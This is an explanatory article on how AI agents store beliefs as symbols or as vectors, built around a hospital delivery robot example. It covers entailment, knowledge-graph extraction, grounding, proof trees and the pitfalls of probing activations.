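# Symbolic and embedding-based representations of belief in AI agents: interpretability and verification

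## What it means for an agent to store a belief as symbols or as vectors

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do. It can rarely observe everything it needs when it chooses, so it has to store information, such as which doors were open an hour ago. The two main options for its builders are to write this information down as symbols, such as facts in a database with rules for combining them, or to let a neural network hold it as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The choice affects whether anyone can later find out what the agent takes to be true, and how hard it is to prove something about its behaviour or correct a mistake.

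A belief, as the word is used here, is a state of an agent that represents something as being so and that the agent uses in reasoning or action. What the state represents is a proposition, the content that two sentences share when they mean the same thing, whatever language they are in. Both halves of the definition matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) has the example of a robot that stores, somewhere in its memory, a machine-language sentence giving the chemical formula of water. On the representational view, which most philosophers of mind broadly accept, storage alone does not make this a belief. The sentence must also play a "belief-like" role: the robot must be able to call it up for relevant inferences and for working out how to get what it is after. (A hard disk with an encyclopedia on it believes nothing.)

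Some philosophers reject the view that a belief is an internal representation. According to the entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they identify a belief with a pattern of dispositions to behave, which very different internal mechanisms could share. The representational view is more useful to someone who has to inspect or repair an agent, because it gives that person something to look for. Whether a particular network contains a clearly identifiable representation of a belief is an open question in each case.

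### A delivery robot's beliefs as symbols

Consider a hospital delivery robot that must decide whether it can reach ward 5. It holds three facts:

- `connects(door3, ward5)`
- `connects(door4, ward5)`
- `unlocked(door3)`

It also holds the rule that if D connects to W and D is unlocked, then W is reachable. D and W are variables, so the rule applies to any door and any ward. This representation is symbolic because the beliefs are discrete expressions, and someone has explicitly defined their meaning and rules of inference.

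A program can use the rule by working backwards. *Symbolic Reasoning Methods in Neural Architectures and Large Language Models* (Barua, Das and colleagues, 2025) traces this method to a reading of logic from the early 1970s, in which "B if A1 and A2" is also an instruction to prove B by proving A1 and then A2. To prove `reachable(ward5)`, the robot must find a door D for which it can prove `connects(D, ward5)` and `unlocked(D)`. If it tries door 4 first, it finds the connection but no fact about the lock, so it backs up and tries door 3. Both conditions hold for door 3, so the robot now has a derived belief, one that it holds because it follows from others.

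The relation that licenses this step is entailment. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a candidate standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines it through possible arrangements of the world: A entails B if every arrangement that makes A true also makes B true. The companion document, W3C's *RDF 1.2 Semantics* (2026), makes the definition mathematical. An interpretation I assigns a thing to each name and a set of pairs to each relation, and `connects(door3, ward5)` is true under I if the pair of things named is in the set for "connects". A collection of statements G then entails E when

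I(G) = true implies I(E) = true, for every interpretation I.

Ward 5 is reachable in every interpretation that satisfies the robot's facts and its rule, so the robot's beliefs entail that ward 5 is reachable. Door 4 is locked in some of these interpretations and unlocked in others, so the robot's beliefs entail neither, and it has no belief yet about whether door 4 is locked. A robot that mistakes this lack of belief for a belief that the door is locked will turn back from doors it could have opened.

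An agent's facts can also entail statements that the agent has not yet derived. W3C notes that an application does not have to make an inference just because it is valid. Before the robot runs its search, its facts already entail `reachable(ward5)`, though the statement is nowhere in its memory. Philosophers sometimes call a statement like this a tacit belief, meaning one that a thinker could easily derive from what it already believes. An inspector who reads only the stored facts will miss tacit beliefs.

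Many symbolic stores hold facts as triples, which link a subject to an object by a named relation. A collection of triples is a knowledge graph. The first two facts fit this form directly, as in door3, connects, ward5. `unlocked(door3)` has only one argument, so a builder has to rewrite it, for example as door3, lockState, unlocked. The new version of the standard also lets a builder mention a triple without asserting it. If a porter says that door 4 is unlocked, the graph can record the porter's claim without asserting that it is true. The robot then stores a representation of "door 4 is unlocked" without believing it, which is the distinction the philosophers' robot was meant to illustrate.

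Nothing in this notation ties the name `door3` to a particular door. W3C does not specify what most names refer to. Linking names to the things they refer to, known as grounding, is a separate problem.

### The same situation as a vector

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. An embedding is a vector that represents something, such as a word, a sentence, an entity, or a whole situation. A neural network turns vectors into other vectors, layer by layer, by multiplying and adding with its weights. The weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the network is in use. The vector that a layer computes for a particular input is called an activation.

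Suppose the robot has no store of facts, only a network that turns camera images into motor commands, and one of the network's layers has two numbers. When the robot is in front of door 3, which is unlocked, the layer's activation is (1.6, 0.4). Neither number may mean "unlocked" by itself, as some invented readings from the same layer illustrate.

| Situation | Activation | First number minus second |
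|---|---|---|
| Door 3 unlocked, ordinary light | (1.6, 0.4) | 1.2 |
| Door 3 locked, bright light | (1.6, 2.8) | −1.2 |
| Door 3 locked, dim light | (−0.8, 0.4) | −1.2 |

The first number is 1.6 whether the door is unlocked or locked, and the second can be 0.4 either way. Only the difference between them follows the lock, while their sum follows the light (2.0, 4.4 and −0.4). So the vector carries two pieces of information, each spread over both numbers. A real layer may have thousands of numbers, and the inspector doesn't know in advance which combination to check. The usual way to look for it is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. Even if the difference matched the lock perfectly, it would count as a belief in the sense above only if the later layers also used it to steer the robot.

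Activations are one of four places where vectors can hold an agent's beliefs, and they last the shortest time. When the robot turns away from the door, activations from the next image replace (1.6, 0.4). Some systems keep such vectors for later use. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) calls experience "latent memory" when a system retains it as activations without changing any weights.

If training taught the robot's network that ward 5 lies behind doors 3 and 4, that knowledge stays in the weights when the robot is switched off, though no engineer chose where to store it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, call this parametric memory, information that is stored in the statistical patterns of the parameters and that the model uses implicitly as it computes. The contrast between weights and activations resembles the one philosophers draw between standing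 beliefs, which a person holds even when not thinking about them, and occurrent beliefs, which are currently in mind. The resemblance is loose, because a standing belief is usually thought of as a separate item, and a fact in the weights may not be one.

A vector index is a store of embedded texts outside the network. The agent retrieves the texts whose vectors are most similar to the vector of a query. The robot might keep the note "Night porter unlocked door 3 at 07:10" and retrieve it when it needs to know the way into ward 5. The agent uses the vectors only to find notes, and the notes themselves are still text. A person can read every note but may still be unable to tell why the agent retrieved one and not another.

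The remaining place is an embedding of a knowledge graph, in which every entity and every relation gets a vector of its own. In TransE, an early method that Barua and colleagues describe, training adjusts the vectors until, for each true triple, the subject's vector plus the relation's vector lands near the object's vector. Applied to the robot's graph, this gives

door3 + connects ≈ ward5
door4 + connects ≈ ward5

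and hence, by subtraction, door3 ≈ door4. The method has difficulty whenever several subjects share one object, because a single shift cannot keep them apart. Now add the lock. If door3 + lockState ≈ unlocked, then door4 + lockState ≈ unlocked as well, and the embedding gives a high score to a claim for which the robot has no evidence at all. As a guess worth checking, that might be useful (filling gaps in graphs is one of the main uses of these methods). As a belief to act on, it is a mistake that the symbolic store did not make. Other methods have other faults: DistMult gives a triple and its reverse the same score, which does no harm for "is next to" and is wrong for "opens".

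### Memory in plain sentences

Many current agents run on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and store much of their information as ordinary prose. The robot might write itself this note: "Porter says door 3 is open. Door 4 also leads to ward 5, lock not checked." Natural-language memory is as easy to read as a fact base, and often easier, but it has no definition of what follows from it. "Open" might mean unlocked or standing ajar, and no rule determines whether the robot should conclude that ward 5 is reachable. The language model computes the answer anew each time, through its activations. According to Barua and colleagues, the reasoning that such models write out is often inconsistent and cannot guarantee logical correctness without an external check.

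Hu and colleagues classify both plain text and graphs as token-level memory because both consist of discrete units outside the model that a person can inspect and modify. This grouping makes sense when the question is who can read the memory, but it leaves out a difference that matters for proof. Unlike a paragraph of notes, a graph can come with an exact definition of entailment.

Designers choose text largely because people can read it. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026), which presents the dialogue memory Threader, rejects storage in weights because updates take substantial resources to revise and can interfere with what the model already knows. It rejects latent vectors because they are hard to edit or to trace to anything a speaker said. Threader keeps the raw dialogue instead. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar ranking in *Learning to Remember*, their survey of memory for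 language models. They rate external stores strongest for recording where an item came from and for logging its deletion, and memory inside the model weakest for auditing. These are assessments of design rather than measurements, and Han and colleagues add that an external memory is only as good as the processes that write to it and retrieve from it.

### Reading a belief and proving a property

An agent's beliefs are interpretable to the extent that a person can find out what the agent believes and why. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a specification (a precise statement of the desired property) in every case the model covers. As the robot example shows, a builder can achieve either one without the other.

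If a night porter locks door 3 without telling the robot, the fact base still contains `unlocked(door3)`. Anyone can read that belief and see that it is why the robot thinks ward 5 is reachable. But nobody has proved that the robot never plans a route through a locked door, and in this case it will plan one. The robot's reasoning is sound, meaning that it never derives a false conclusion from true premises, but soundness doesn't prevent false conclusions when a premise is out of date.

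The reverse case needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose the network limits both numbers of its two-number activation to the range from −3 to 3, and computes the robot's speed, in metres per second, as 0.2 times the first plus 0.1 times the second. The speed can then never exceed 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.9. That is a proof, and it covers every camera image the robot could ever receive, including ones nobody has thought of. It requires no idea of what either number represents. (It also covers only the model. If a wheel motor misreads its command, the theorem stays true and the robot goes faster.)

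Symbols help with both interpretation and verification, but through separate features. Suppose someone renames every item in the fact base, so that `unlocked(door3)` becomes `p4(x17)`, and changes the rule to match. Every proof about the system still holds, because proofs depend on the defined rules of inference. But a human reader who relied on the names can no longer tell what the facts mean.

### Logic, networks and their combination

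The symbolic approach grew out of early programs that stored expertise as rules of the form "IF condition THEN action". Those rules were procedures without a formal meaning. Logic programming, which appeared in the early 1970s, gave them one. The language Prolog treated a set of logical clauses as a program and running it as a search for a proof. Automated theorem provers pursued the same aim more generally. Many use resolution, which tests whether premises entail a conclusion by adding the conclusion's denial to the premises and looking for a contradiction. As Barua and colleagues recount, engineers later used such provers to check software, and later reasoners did similar work on formal vocabularies for particular domains. But people had to encode the knowledge by hand, and the systems were brittle when it was incomplete or expressed in ordinary language.

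Connectionism began with networks of simple nodes joined by adjustable weights, and its critics questioned whether such networks could have the structure that thought appears to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor observed that anyone who can think that dogs are insipid and cats resplendent can also think the reverse. He took this as evidence that thought uses sentence-like representations with parts that recombine. The debate was still unresolved when researchers developed embeddings such as TransE, which represent symbolic facts as vectors, and language models, which learn from general text. Many agents now combine the symbolic and connectionist approaches. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) surveys language-model agents that extract content from their experience, store it as a graph and retrieve it to support reasoning. *AI Meets Brain*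 (2025), another survey, describes a system that turns a dialogue into a knowledge graph and answers questions by searching the graph in several steps, so a person can trace each answer back to the conversation.

The same contrast appears in work on how a machine should represent other people's beliefs. A household robot may need to know, for example, that its owner wrongly thinks the cup is in the drawer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, sort the methods into four groups: symbolic beliefs, probability distributions, distributed activation vectors, and architectures built around belief, desire and intention. In their view, symbols and belief-desire-intention architectures let a researcher trace the reasoning but adapt poorly to new situations, while vectors and probabilities adapt well but are harder to interpret.

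That claim fits vectors such as the robot's two-number layer. It is less convincing for probabilities, since "there is an 85% chance that the cup is on the table" is as readable as any triple, though how the system arrived at 85% may be obscure. The review's symbolic group also includes plain sentences of the form "Agent A believes X", so part of the readability that Liu and colleagues credit to symbols comes from ordinary language, which supplies no rules of inference. They do not treat the trade-off as fixed, and point to recent attempts to use linear decoding to recover readable belief statements from a language model's activations.

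## Forming beliefs from ambiguous observations

A porter messages the delivery robot, "Ward 5 is closed." He may mean that someone has locked the ward's doors, so the robot can't get in. He may also mean that the ward is admitting no new patients, but the robot can still enter and the patients already there still need their medicines. To tell which he meant, the robot needs other evidence, such as what it sees on the way or the porter's answer to a question. Whether it can use that evidence depends on how it stored the message.

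### Turning the message into a triple

To add the message to a knowledge graph, an extraction program picks out the phrases that name things, here "Ward 5", and then matches each phrase to an entity in the graph, a step known as entity linking. A hospital with two buildings may have a Ward 5 in each, which is an example of polysemy. Staff may also call the same ward "Ward 5" in one message and "Maternity" in the next, which is an example of synonymy. Krishnamurthy and Mitchell (2011) built a program called ConceptResolver to handle both problems. It treats phrases and concepts as separate items. It infers what types of thing a phrase can name, creates concepts accordingly, and then looks for different phrases that share a concept.

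The extraction program must also choose a relation. The robot's graph has no relation for "closed", only those that its builders defined. If the porter meant the locks, the program should write

- door3, lockState, locked
- door4, lockState, locked

and if he meant admissions, it should write

- ward5, admissions, suspended

Both interpretations are more precise than what the porter wrote. If the program concludes that the ward is locked, but the porter meant that it was closed to admissions, the robot will fail to deliver medicines to a ward it could have entered, even though every step of its reasoning is valid.

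The builder can postpone the choice by storing both readings as candidates with weights, without asserting either. Suppose the robot gives the lock reading a probability of 0.4 and the admissions reading 0.6. On its way it sees a visitor walk out through door 3. It puts the chance of such a sight at 0.1 if the doors are locked and at 0.5 if only admissions have stopped. Bayes' rule then gives

P(locked | visitor) = (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.04 / 0.34 ≈ 0.12

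and the robot has good reason to try the door.

The robot has to store the candidate readings as mutually exclusive. If the builder assigns 0.4 and 0.6 to the two readings as if they were independent facts, the robot will calculate a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 that the porter meant both and another 0.24 that he meant neither. Tracking alternatives also takes much more computation as messages accumulate, since ten messages with two readings each allow 1,024 combinations. This is one reason builders of large graphs usually make the program choose a single reading.

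### How accurately programs extract triples

Builders now commonly hand these choices to a language model. *GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on medical abstracts about diabetes. The baseline model, Qwen3-32B, read the abstracts in chunks and extracted triples. The researchers kept only triples that used one of 28 relations from a medical vocabulary. The same model, acting as a judge with a different prompt, then checked each triple against its source text and accepted 40.2% of them. The judge rejected "diabetes, has_finding_site, urban area", for example. In the vocabulary, a finding site is a part of the body, but the model had taken "site" to mean a place.

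The alternative, GraphMERT, is a network with only 80 million weights. Its training data consists of 350,000 abstracts and 28,533 triples from the vocabulary. Each training example is a row of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), with seven empty slots attached to each token. Where the text contains the subject of a known triple, the triple's object goes in the slots, and the relation labels the link between them. Training hides some of the tokens and slots and adjusts the weights until the network can fill them in. This teaches the network how each relation is used across the collection.

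To extract a new triple, a language model finds a subject in the text and suggests a relation, and GraphMERT predicts the 20 most likely tokens for the object. The language model combines some of these tokens into a phrase. The program discards phrases that contain any token outside those 20, then discards triples whose embeddings are not similar enough to that of the source text. This process reduced about 1.76 million candidates to 109,293 distinct triples.

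The judge accepted 69.8% of GraphMERT's triples as supported by their sources. On a separate test of whether each triple uses its relation properly, GraphMERT scored 68.7% and the baseline 43.0%. But the same judge approved only 53.4% of the triples taken from the expert-compiled medical vocabulary, so either many of those triples are bad or the judge is unreliable. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, approved 82.5% of the experts' triples, 81.3% of GraphMERT's and 66.0% of the baseline's. GraphMERT therefore still beat the baseline under the second judge, but by a smaller margin.

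It is less clear whether a small specialised network beats a large general one. Belova and colleagues also extracted triples with Grok 4 Fast, a far larger language model. The first judge rated Grok's triples higher than GraphMERT's for support from the source text (79.4% against 69.8%), while the second rated GraphMERT's higher (79.7% against 73.3%). A language model answered 59.4% of 69 medical questions correctly using GraphMERT's graph and 50.2% using the baseline's. However, Belova and colleagues had used this kind of question to tune their settings, and the baseline outperformed GraphMERT when they loosened the threshold for matching training triples to text.

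Entity linking was even weaker. The program found a vocabulary match for only about 48% of the 117,317 subjects it picked out, though some of the others may have had no entry.

Belova and colleagues also wrote a deliberately misleading passage. It describes slight brain abnormalities in people with chronic kidney disease, and the task was to name the disease's finding site. Of four leading models from 2025, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly named the kidney. The other models' mistake is somewhat understandable, because the passage explicitly describes "observable findings" in the brain. Someone who didn't know how the vocabulary defines a finding site could easily have given the same answer.

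### When early errors breed later ones

A wrong triple does more damage if the program relies on it to interpret the next text. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) was designed to use extracted facts this way. It began reading the web on 12 January 2010 and ran around the clock, according to slides by its leader at Carnegie Mellon University (Mitchell (2014), in *Never Ending Language Learning*). Its builders gave it a set of categories and relations, about a dozen examples of each, and occasional help from human trainers. Every day it had to extract more facts and learn to extract them better than the day before.

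NELL postponed some choices about which facts to accept. Carlson (2010) describes a store divided into candidate facts and beliefs. Several components proposed candidates, and another, the knowledge integrator, decided which to promote. According to an early report in The Escapist, a candidate became a belief if it came from a trusted source or if several less trusted sources agreed on it.

The same report put NELL's accuracy at about 74% after a few months and 440,000 items, which would mean roughly 114,000 errors. NELL had classified "persistent cookies", files that websites store on a computer, as a baked good, and the First Amendment as a musical instrument.

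The cookie error could spread to other words. A learner that counts persistent cookies among the baked goods will look for phrases in which they occur, such as "delete your persistent cookies", and may conclude that "delete your ..." is a sign of a baked good. It then reads "delete your files" and "delete your history" and adds files and history to the category. Each addition makes the phrase look more reliable. Requiring several sources to agree offers little protection, because the learner applies the same faulty pattern to all of them. Researchers call this semantic drift, and a few doubtful extractions in the early rounds can cause most of it.

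Anyone who read the contents of a category, such as baked goods, could see that it had drifted and could often guess which item had started the drift. But according to The Escapist, NELL had no procedure for unlearning a belief. ConceptResolver, which Krishnamurthy and Mitchell built for NELL a year later, addressed one cause of the drift by letting a single phrase name several things. After more than four years of running, NELL held too many beliefs for anyone to read; Hruschka, in *NELL*, reports 70 million interconnected beliefs.

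### What happens to the message inside a network

A language model can read "Ward 5 is closed" without choosing a relation at all. It replaces each token with a vector, and its layers then adjust the vectors in the light of the surrounding text. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, explain that training to predict the next token gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts. The vector for "closed" therefore shifts with what comes before it. In the invented example below, the first number measures how strongly the vector suggests locks and the second how strongly it suggests admissions. (Real vectors are rarely so tidy, as the robot's two-number layer illustrated.)

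| Text | Vector for "closed" |
|---|---|
| The night porter has the keys. Ward 5 is closed. | (1.9, 0.3) |
| All the beds are full. Ward 5 is closed. | (0.2, 1.8) |
| Ward 5 is closed. | (1.0, 1.1) |

In the last row, both readings remain partly active and pass to later layers. So far this is an advantage, because the network has not discarded either reading.

A language model's printed answer usually doesn't show that the observation behind it was ambiguous. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but the program around it usually prints just one. Asked whether the robot can deliver to ward 5, the model might give "No" a probability of 0.55 and "Yes" 0.45. The user sees only "No", as they would if its probability had been 0.99. An engineer who recorded the probabilities would learn that the two answers were almost equally probable, but not why, because either an ambiguous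 message or a clear message about a lock that sometimes sticks could produce these numbers.

Predicting the next token does not in itself require a network to report that an observation has two competing interpretations. A builder who wants such a report has to train the network to produce it or add a component that does. A network that controls motors directly might even blend the two interpretations into a command that suits neither, such as driving at half speed towards a locked door.

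Saving the porter's sentence as a note preserves its ambiguity. But the language model interprets the note afresh each time the robot retrieves it, so the model may read "closed" as "locked" on Monday and as "full" on Tuesday, and inspecting the note won't reveal the difference.

### Writing the doubt down

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to state its uncertainty in words. The agent consists of two language models. The first keeps a list of short claims in English, each with one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. After each observation, it rewrites the list using the agent's goal, the old list and the new observation. The second model uses the goal, the updated list and the latest observation to choose an action, without seeing the full history. For the delivery robot, the list might include "It is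 confirmed that the porter called ward 5 closed" and "It is possible that door 3 is locked".

Both models learn by reinforcement, which means that training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The second model earns a reward when the agent completes its task. The reward for the list is

R = format × ¼ (tracking + correctness + diversity + success)

The format term cancels all the other rewards if the list is malformed. The tracking term measures whether the model has added new facts and removed claims that the latest observation contradicts. For the correctness term, a third language model compares the claims with the true state of the environment and gives half credit to a true claim with the wrong label. The success term is the outcome of the task. The diversity term rewards the model for using all the labels evenly, even though an agent that has searched every room has no reason to label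 a seventh of its claims doubtful.

Singh and colleagues tested Agent-BRACE on text adventure games in which it explores rooms, finds objects or cooks a meal. They used two small models and compared each with the same model trained to choose actions directly from the history. With the smaller model, Agent-BRACE completed 72.8% of the games, against 58.3% for direct training. With the larger, it completed 79.3% against 74.0%. On the cooking games, however, the larger model did better with direct training (75.5% against 69.0%). On a separate set of household tasks, the scores were 30.7% and 27.9%.

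When Singh and colleagues removed degrees of doubt by cutting the seven labels down to "confirmed" and "unknown", the larger model's average fell from 79.3% to 65.3% and the smaller one's from 72.8% to 68.3%. An agent with only these two labels can still mark something as unknown, but it can't record that one possibility is more likely than another.

The labels are less accurate than one might expect from the game scores. Singh and colleagues convert each label to a probability p and compute the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where o is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Agent-BRACE started at 0.40 and improved to 0.28 by step 14. By the paper's own figures, the score never fell below 0.25, although Singh and colleagues describe it as well below that level.

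The conversion is partly at fault because it counts "unknown" as a probability of zero, as if the claim were false. In the first few steps, 68% of the claims labeled "unknown" were true, so their average score was 0.68. It would have been 0.25 if "unknown" had counted as 50%. Labels at the other end of the scale were dependable, and at least 95% of "confirmed" claims were true.

The uncertainty in these games comes mostly from rooms the agent hasn't visited. The experiment supports keeping graded beliefs about what the agent hasn't seen, but it doesn't test whether the model would detect that a message has two meanings.

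### What connects a belief to the ward

Even after the robot has settled on a reading, something has to connect its record to a particular door. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more characters and never to a thing in the world. He argued that the symbols in a symbolic program likewise have meaning only for the people who read them. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends the point to ordinary text, which is just as ungrounded.

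Harnad proposed tying symbols to the senses. Some internal representations would preserve the shapes that objects project onto the system's sensors, and others would pick out the features that distinguish categories. He expected neural networks to supply both kinds and symbolic programs to build on these representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only links one representation to another within the system. If the symbol `door3` gets its meaning from a stored image of the door, the image still needs a connection to the door.

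"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five things that researchers have called grounding: links to sensory representations, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, to entries in a knowledge base, and to things in the world. Only the last, called referential grounding, answers Harnad's question. Entity linking is the knowledge-base kind. It connects the phrase "Ward 5" to the entry `ward5` but doesn't explain what connects the entry to the ward itself.

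Embedding vectors have the same difficulty. A language model trained on text has access only to statistical relations between tokens, and Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. They illustrate it with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a very clever octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages, and starts replying in place of one of the islanders. The octopus may produce sensible sentences about coconuts without ever having encountered one.

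Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless think that some language models solve the problem. In a blog post summarising the published version of their paper, they set two conditions for an internal state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have preserved it because it carries that information. The difference between the two numbers in the robot's layer would qualify if it varied with the lock and if training had kept it because it helped the robot get through doors.

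A language model can meet the first condition indirectly, because people who see wards and doors wrote the text it learned from. People learn about quarks and ancient cities in a similarly indirect way. The second condition is harder to meet, because training on text rewards a model for predicting words. Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly argue that the further training developers give to chatbots preserves internal states that track how things are when it rewards accurate answers. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone can be enough in narrow domains. Networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game have developed internal states that encode the position on the board and affect their output.

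On this account, cameras and wheels are neither necessary nor sufficient for connecting a model's vectors to the world. Putting a language model on a robot to issue commands gives its vectors no new connection to doors. Training perception and action together might create one, because success then depends on what is in front of the robot.

Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a state can represent something, and expressly not that the system understands. Their claim is therefore unaffected by one reader's objection, in the comments under the post, that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. A harder objection from another comment is that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple feedback controller because those states guide successful behaviour, so a central heating system may meet the two conditions for representation. One could accept that result,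 but representation would then be much easier to achieve than Harnad had in mind.

Other replies to the symbol grounding problem appeal to how symbols are used. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), Deb Roy simulated language learning from sight and sound in robots, Angelo Cangelosi studied how robots might come to share symbols through social interaction, and Luc Steels argued that the problem was to some extent already solved. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls the problem ill-posed because it assumes that an agent starts with ready-made symbols and must then attach them to the world. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) finds that none of the proposed solutions explains how a state comes to be about something. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential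 grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the vector grounding problem is unsolved.

A builder can make progress without settling the dispute, because the link to the world can fail in ordinary ways under any of these theories. For example, someone may have attached the label for door 3 to the wrong door, or a camera may have slipped and now points at a wall.

### Which mistakes a person can find

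Suppose the porter meant admissions, but the robot concluded that the doors are locked. With a symbolic store, an inspector can read "door3, lockState, locked", walk to the door and find that the belief is false. But the triple doesn't show that the message had another reading, or that "Ward 5" might have referred to the other building. A name like `ward5` may even make the inspector less likely to check for this, and any proof about the robot's routes will assume the triple is true. The remedy is to keep the source, as Belova and colleagues do by making every triple traceable to the passage it came from, so that a reader can check the interpretation as well as the fact.

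If the robot has only a neural network, an inspector can see that it turned back by mistake but cannot tell whether it misread a message, misread a camera image or had a steering fault. If the robot instead saves a note, the inspector can read the ambiguous words but cannot tell which meaning the robot acted on.

Weighted triples and labelled claims make doubt visible, but only among the readings that have been listed. The porter might have meant that ward 5 is closed because of an infection. In that case the doors would be unlocked and nurses could enter, but a robot that visits other wards would have to stay out. The earlier calculation gave locked doors a probability of 0.12 and suspended admissions 0.88, which left nothing for this third reading. Seeing a visitor leave also made the robot more confident that it should go in.

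## Reading out what an agent believes

Suppose a nurse asks the delivery robot why it thinks ward 5 is reachable. If the robot stores its beliefs as symbols, it can show the steps that led it to this one. If it stores them as vectors, someone first has to find the belief among the numbers, and the usual methods for this can give a clear but wrong answer.

### Asking a symbolic store

The robot's reasoner treats the nurse's question as a query, `reachable(ward5)`, and looks for a proof. To explain its answer, it prints the proof as a tree, with each statement above the statements it follows from:

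- `reachable(ward5)`, by the rule, with D = door3 and W = ward5
  - `connects(door3, ward5)`, from the hospital's floor plan
  - `unlocked(door3)`, from the night porter's note, 07:10

The two statements at the bottom are premises, and each has a record of its source. Logic doesn't supply these records, so a builder has to make the robot save them when it receives the facts. The nurse can use them to decide which premise is worth checking, because floor plans rarely change but the porter's note may be hours old.

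The tree records steps the reasoner took, so if the route planner acts on `reachable(ward5)`, the tree shows why the robot set off. A language model asked for its reasons writes new text, which may not match the computation behind its earlier answer.

A conclusion can have more than one proof. Suppose the robot learns that door 4 is unlocked too. Let c3 and c4 stand for the two facts about connections, and u3 and u4 for the two facts about locks. Database researchers summarise all the proofs at once with a polynomial, in which multiplication joins premises that a proof needs together and addition separates alternative proofs:

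reachable(ward5) = c3·u3 + c4·u4

The nurse sets u3 to zero to find out whether the conclusion depends on the 07:10 note. The term c4·u4 remains, so the robot could still reach the ward through door 4. But if the same porter reported both locks, she has to set u3 and u4 to zero together, which leaves no terms. Someone shown two separate proof trees might have taken the second as confirmation of the first.

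If the nurse instead asks why the robot doesn't believe that door 4 is unlocked, and no one has yet told it so, the reasoner has no proof to print. It can only list what it tried and report that no stored fact matched `unlocked(door4)`.

Proofs can also become too numerous or too long to read. A route with 20 junctions and two usable doors at each has 2²⁰ proofs, a little over a million. The polynomial for this route is still short enough to read, because it factors into 20 brackets of two terms each. There is no such simple fix when a single proof is enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about colouring whole numbers with a computer proof that took up about 200 terabytes. A program can check every step of such a proof, which gives people good reason to accept the conclusion, but nobody can read it to find out why the conclusion is true.

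### Names that promise too much

The word `reachable` suggests that the robot can get to the ward. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised names like this in 1976, calling them "wishful mnemonics". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his example of a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and so assumes what he should demonstrate. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

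The robot's rule does not do well on this test:

G0034(W) if G0035(D, W) and G0036(D)

Even a reader who knows that G0035 means "connects" and G0036 means "unlocked" can conclude from G0034(ward5) only that some unlocked door leads to ward 5, not that the robot can get to the door or fit through it. A robot stuck in the basement with a broken lift would still derive `reachable(ward5)`. The builder can add the missing conditions to the rule or pick a more modest name, such as `hasUnlockedDoor`. Otherwise the nurse will read a valid proof and conclude that the robot can get to ward 5, which the proof doesn't show.

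Mitchell extends the criticism to tests of AI systems. A test named after reading comprehension may measure only a narrow version of that skill, and a system may do well on it by exploiting statistical shortcuts. She accepts that experts often use such names as shorthand, but thinks the shorthand can influence them as well as the public. People who study activations face the same risk, because they name the patterns they find.

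### Fitting a probe

When the robot's belief about a lock is a pattern in an activation, there is no expression to query. An inspector can fit a probe instead, in five steps:

1. Collect situations in which the right answer is known, such as photographs of doors whose locks someone has checked.
2. Run each one through the network and record the activation at a chosen layer.
3. Fit a simple classifier that predicts "unlocked" or "locked" from the activation.
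4. Test the classifier on new kinds of situation, such as other doors or other lighting.
5. Intervene by changing the activation along the direction that the probe uses, and observe whether the robot's behaviour changes as predicted.

One of the simplest classifiers uses the difference between two averages. Suppose that the average activation in the robot's two-number layer is (2, 1) for the photographs of unlocked doors and (0, 1) for those of locked doors. The probe's direction w is the first average minus the second, and its threshold is the midpoint m:

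w = (2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0)
m = (1, 1)
score(h) = w · (h − m)

The activation (1.6, 0.4) gets a score of 2 × (1.6 − 1) + 0 × (0.4 − 1) = 1.2. A positive score means "unlocked", and door 3 was unlocked when the robot computed this activation.

However, the probe has a fault that appears only in the fourth step. When door 3 was locked and the light was bright, the same layer gave (1.6, 2.8). This also scores 1.2, so the probe classifies the locked door as unlocked.

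The problem comes from the photographs, in which the unlocked doors were better lit. The sum of the two numbers, which follows the light, averages 3 for the unlocked doors and 1 for the locked ones. The direction (2, 0) equals (1, −1) + (1, 1), so it mixes lock and light equally. The probe might still score perfectly on further photographs from the same session.

If the inspector matches the lighting, the averages might be (1.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.6) instead. The new direction is (1.2, −1.2), and the midpoint is still (1, 1). The probe now gives the locked door in bright light a score of −1.44, and it also classifies the locked door in dim light correctly.

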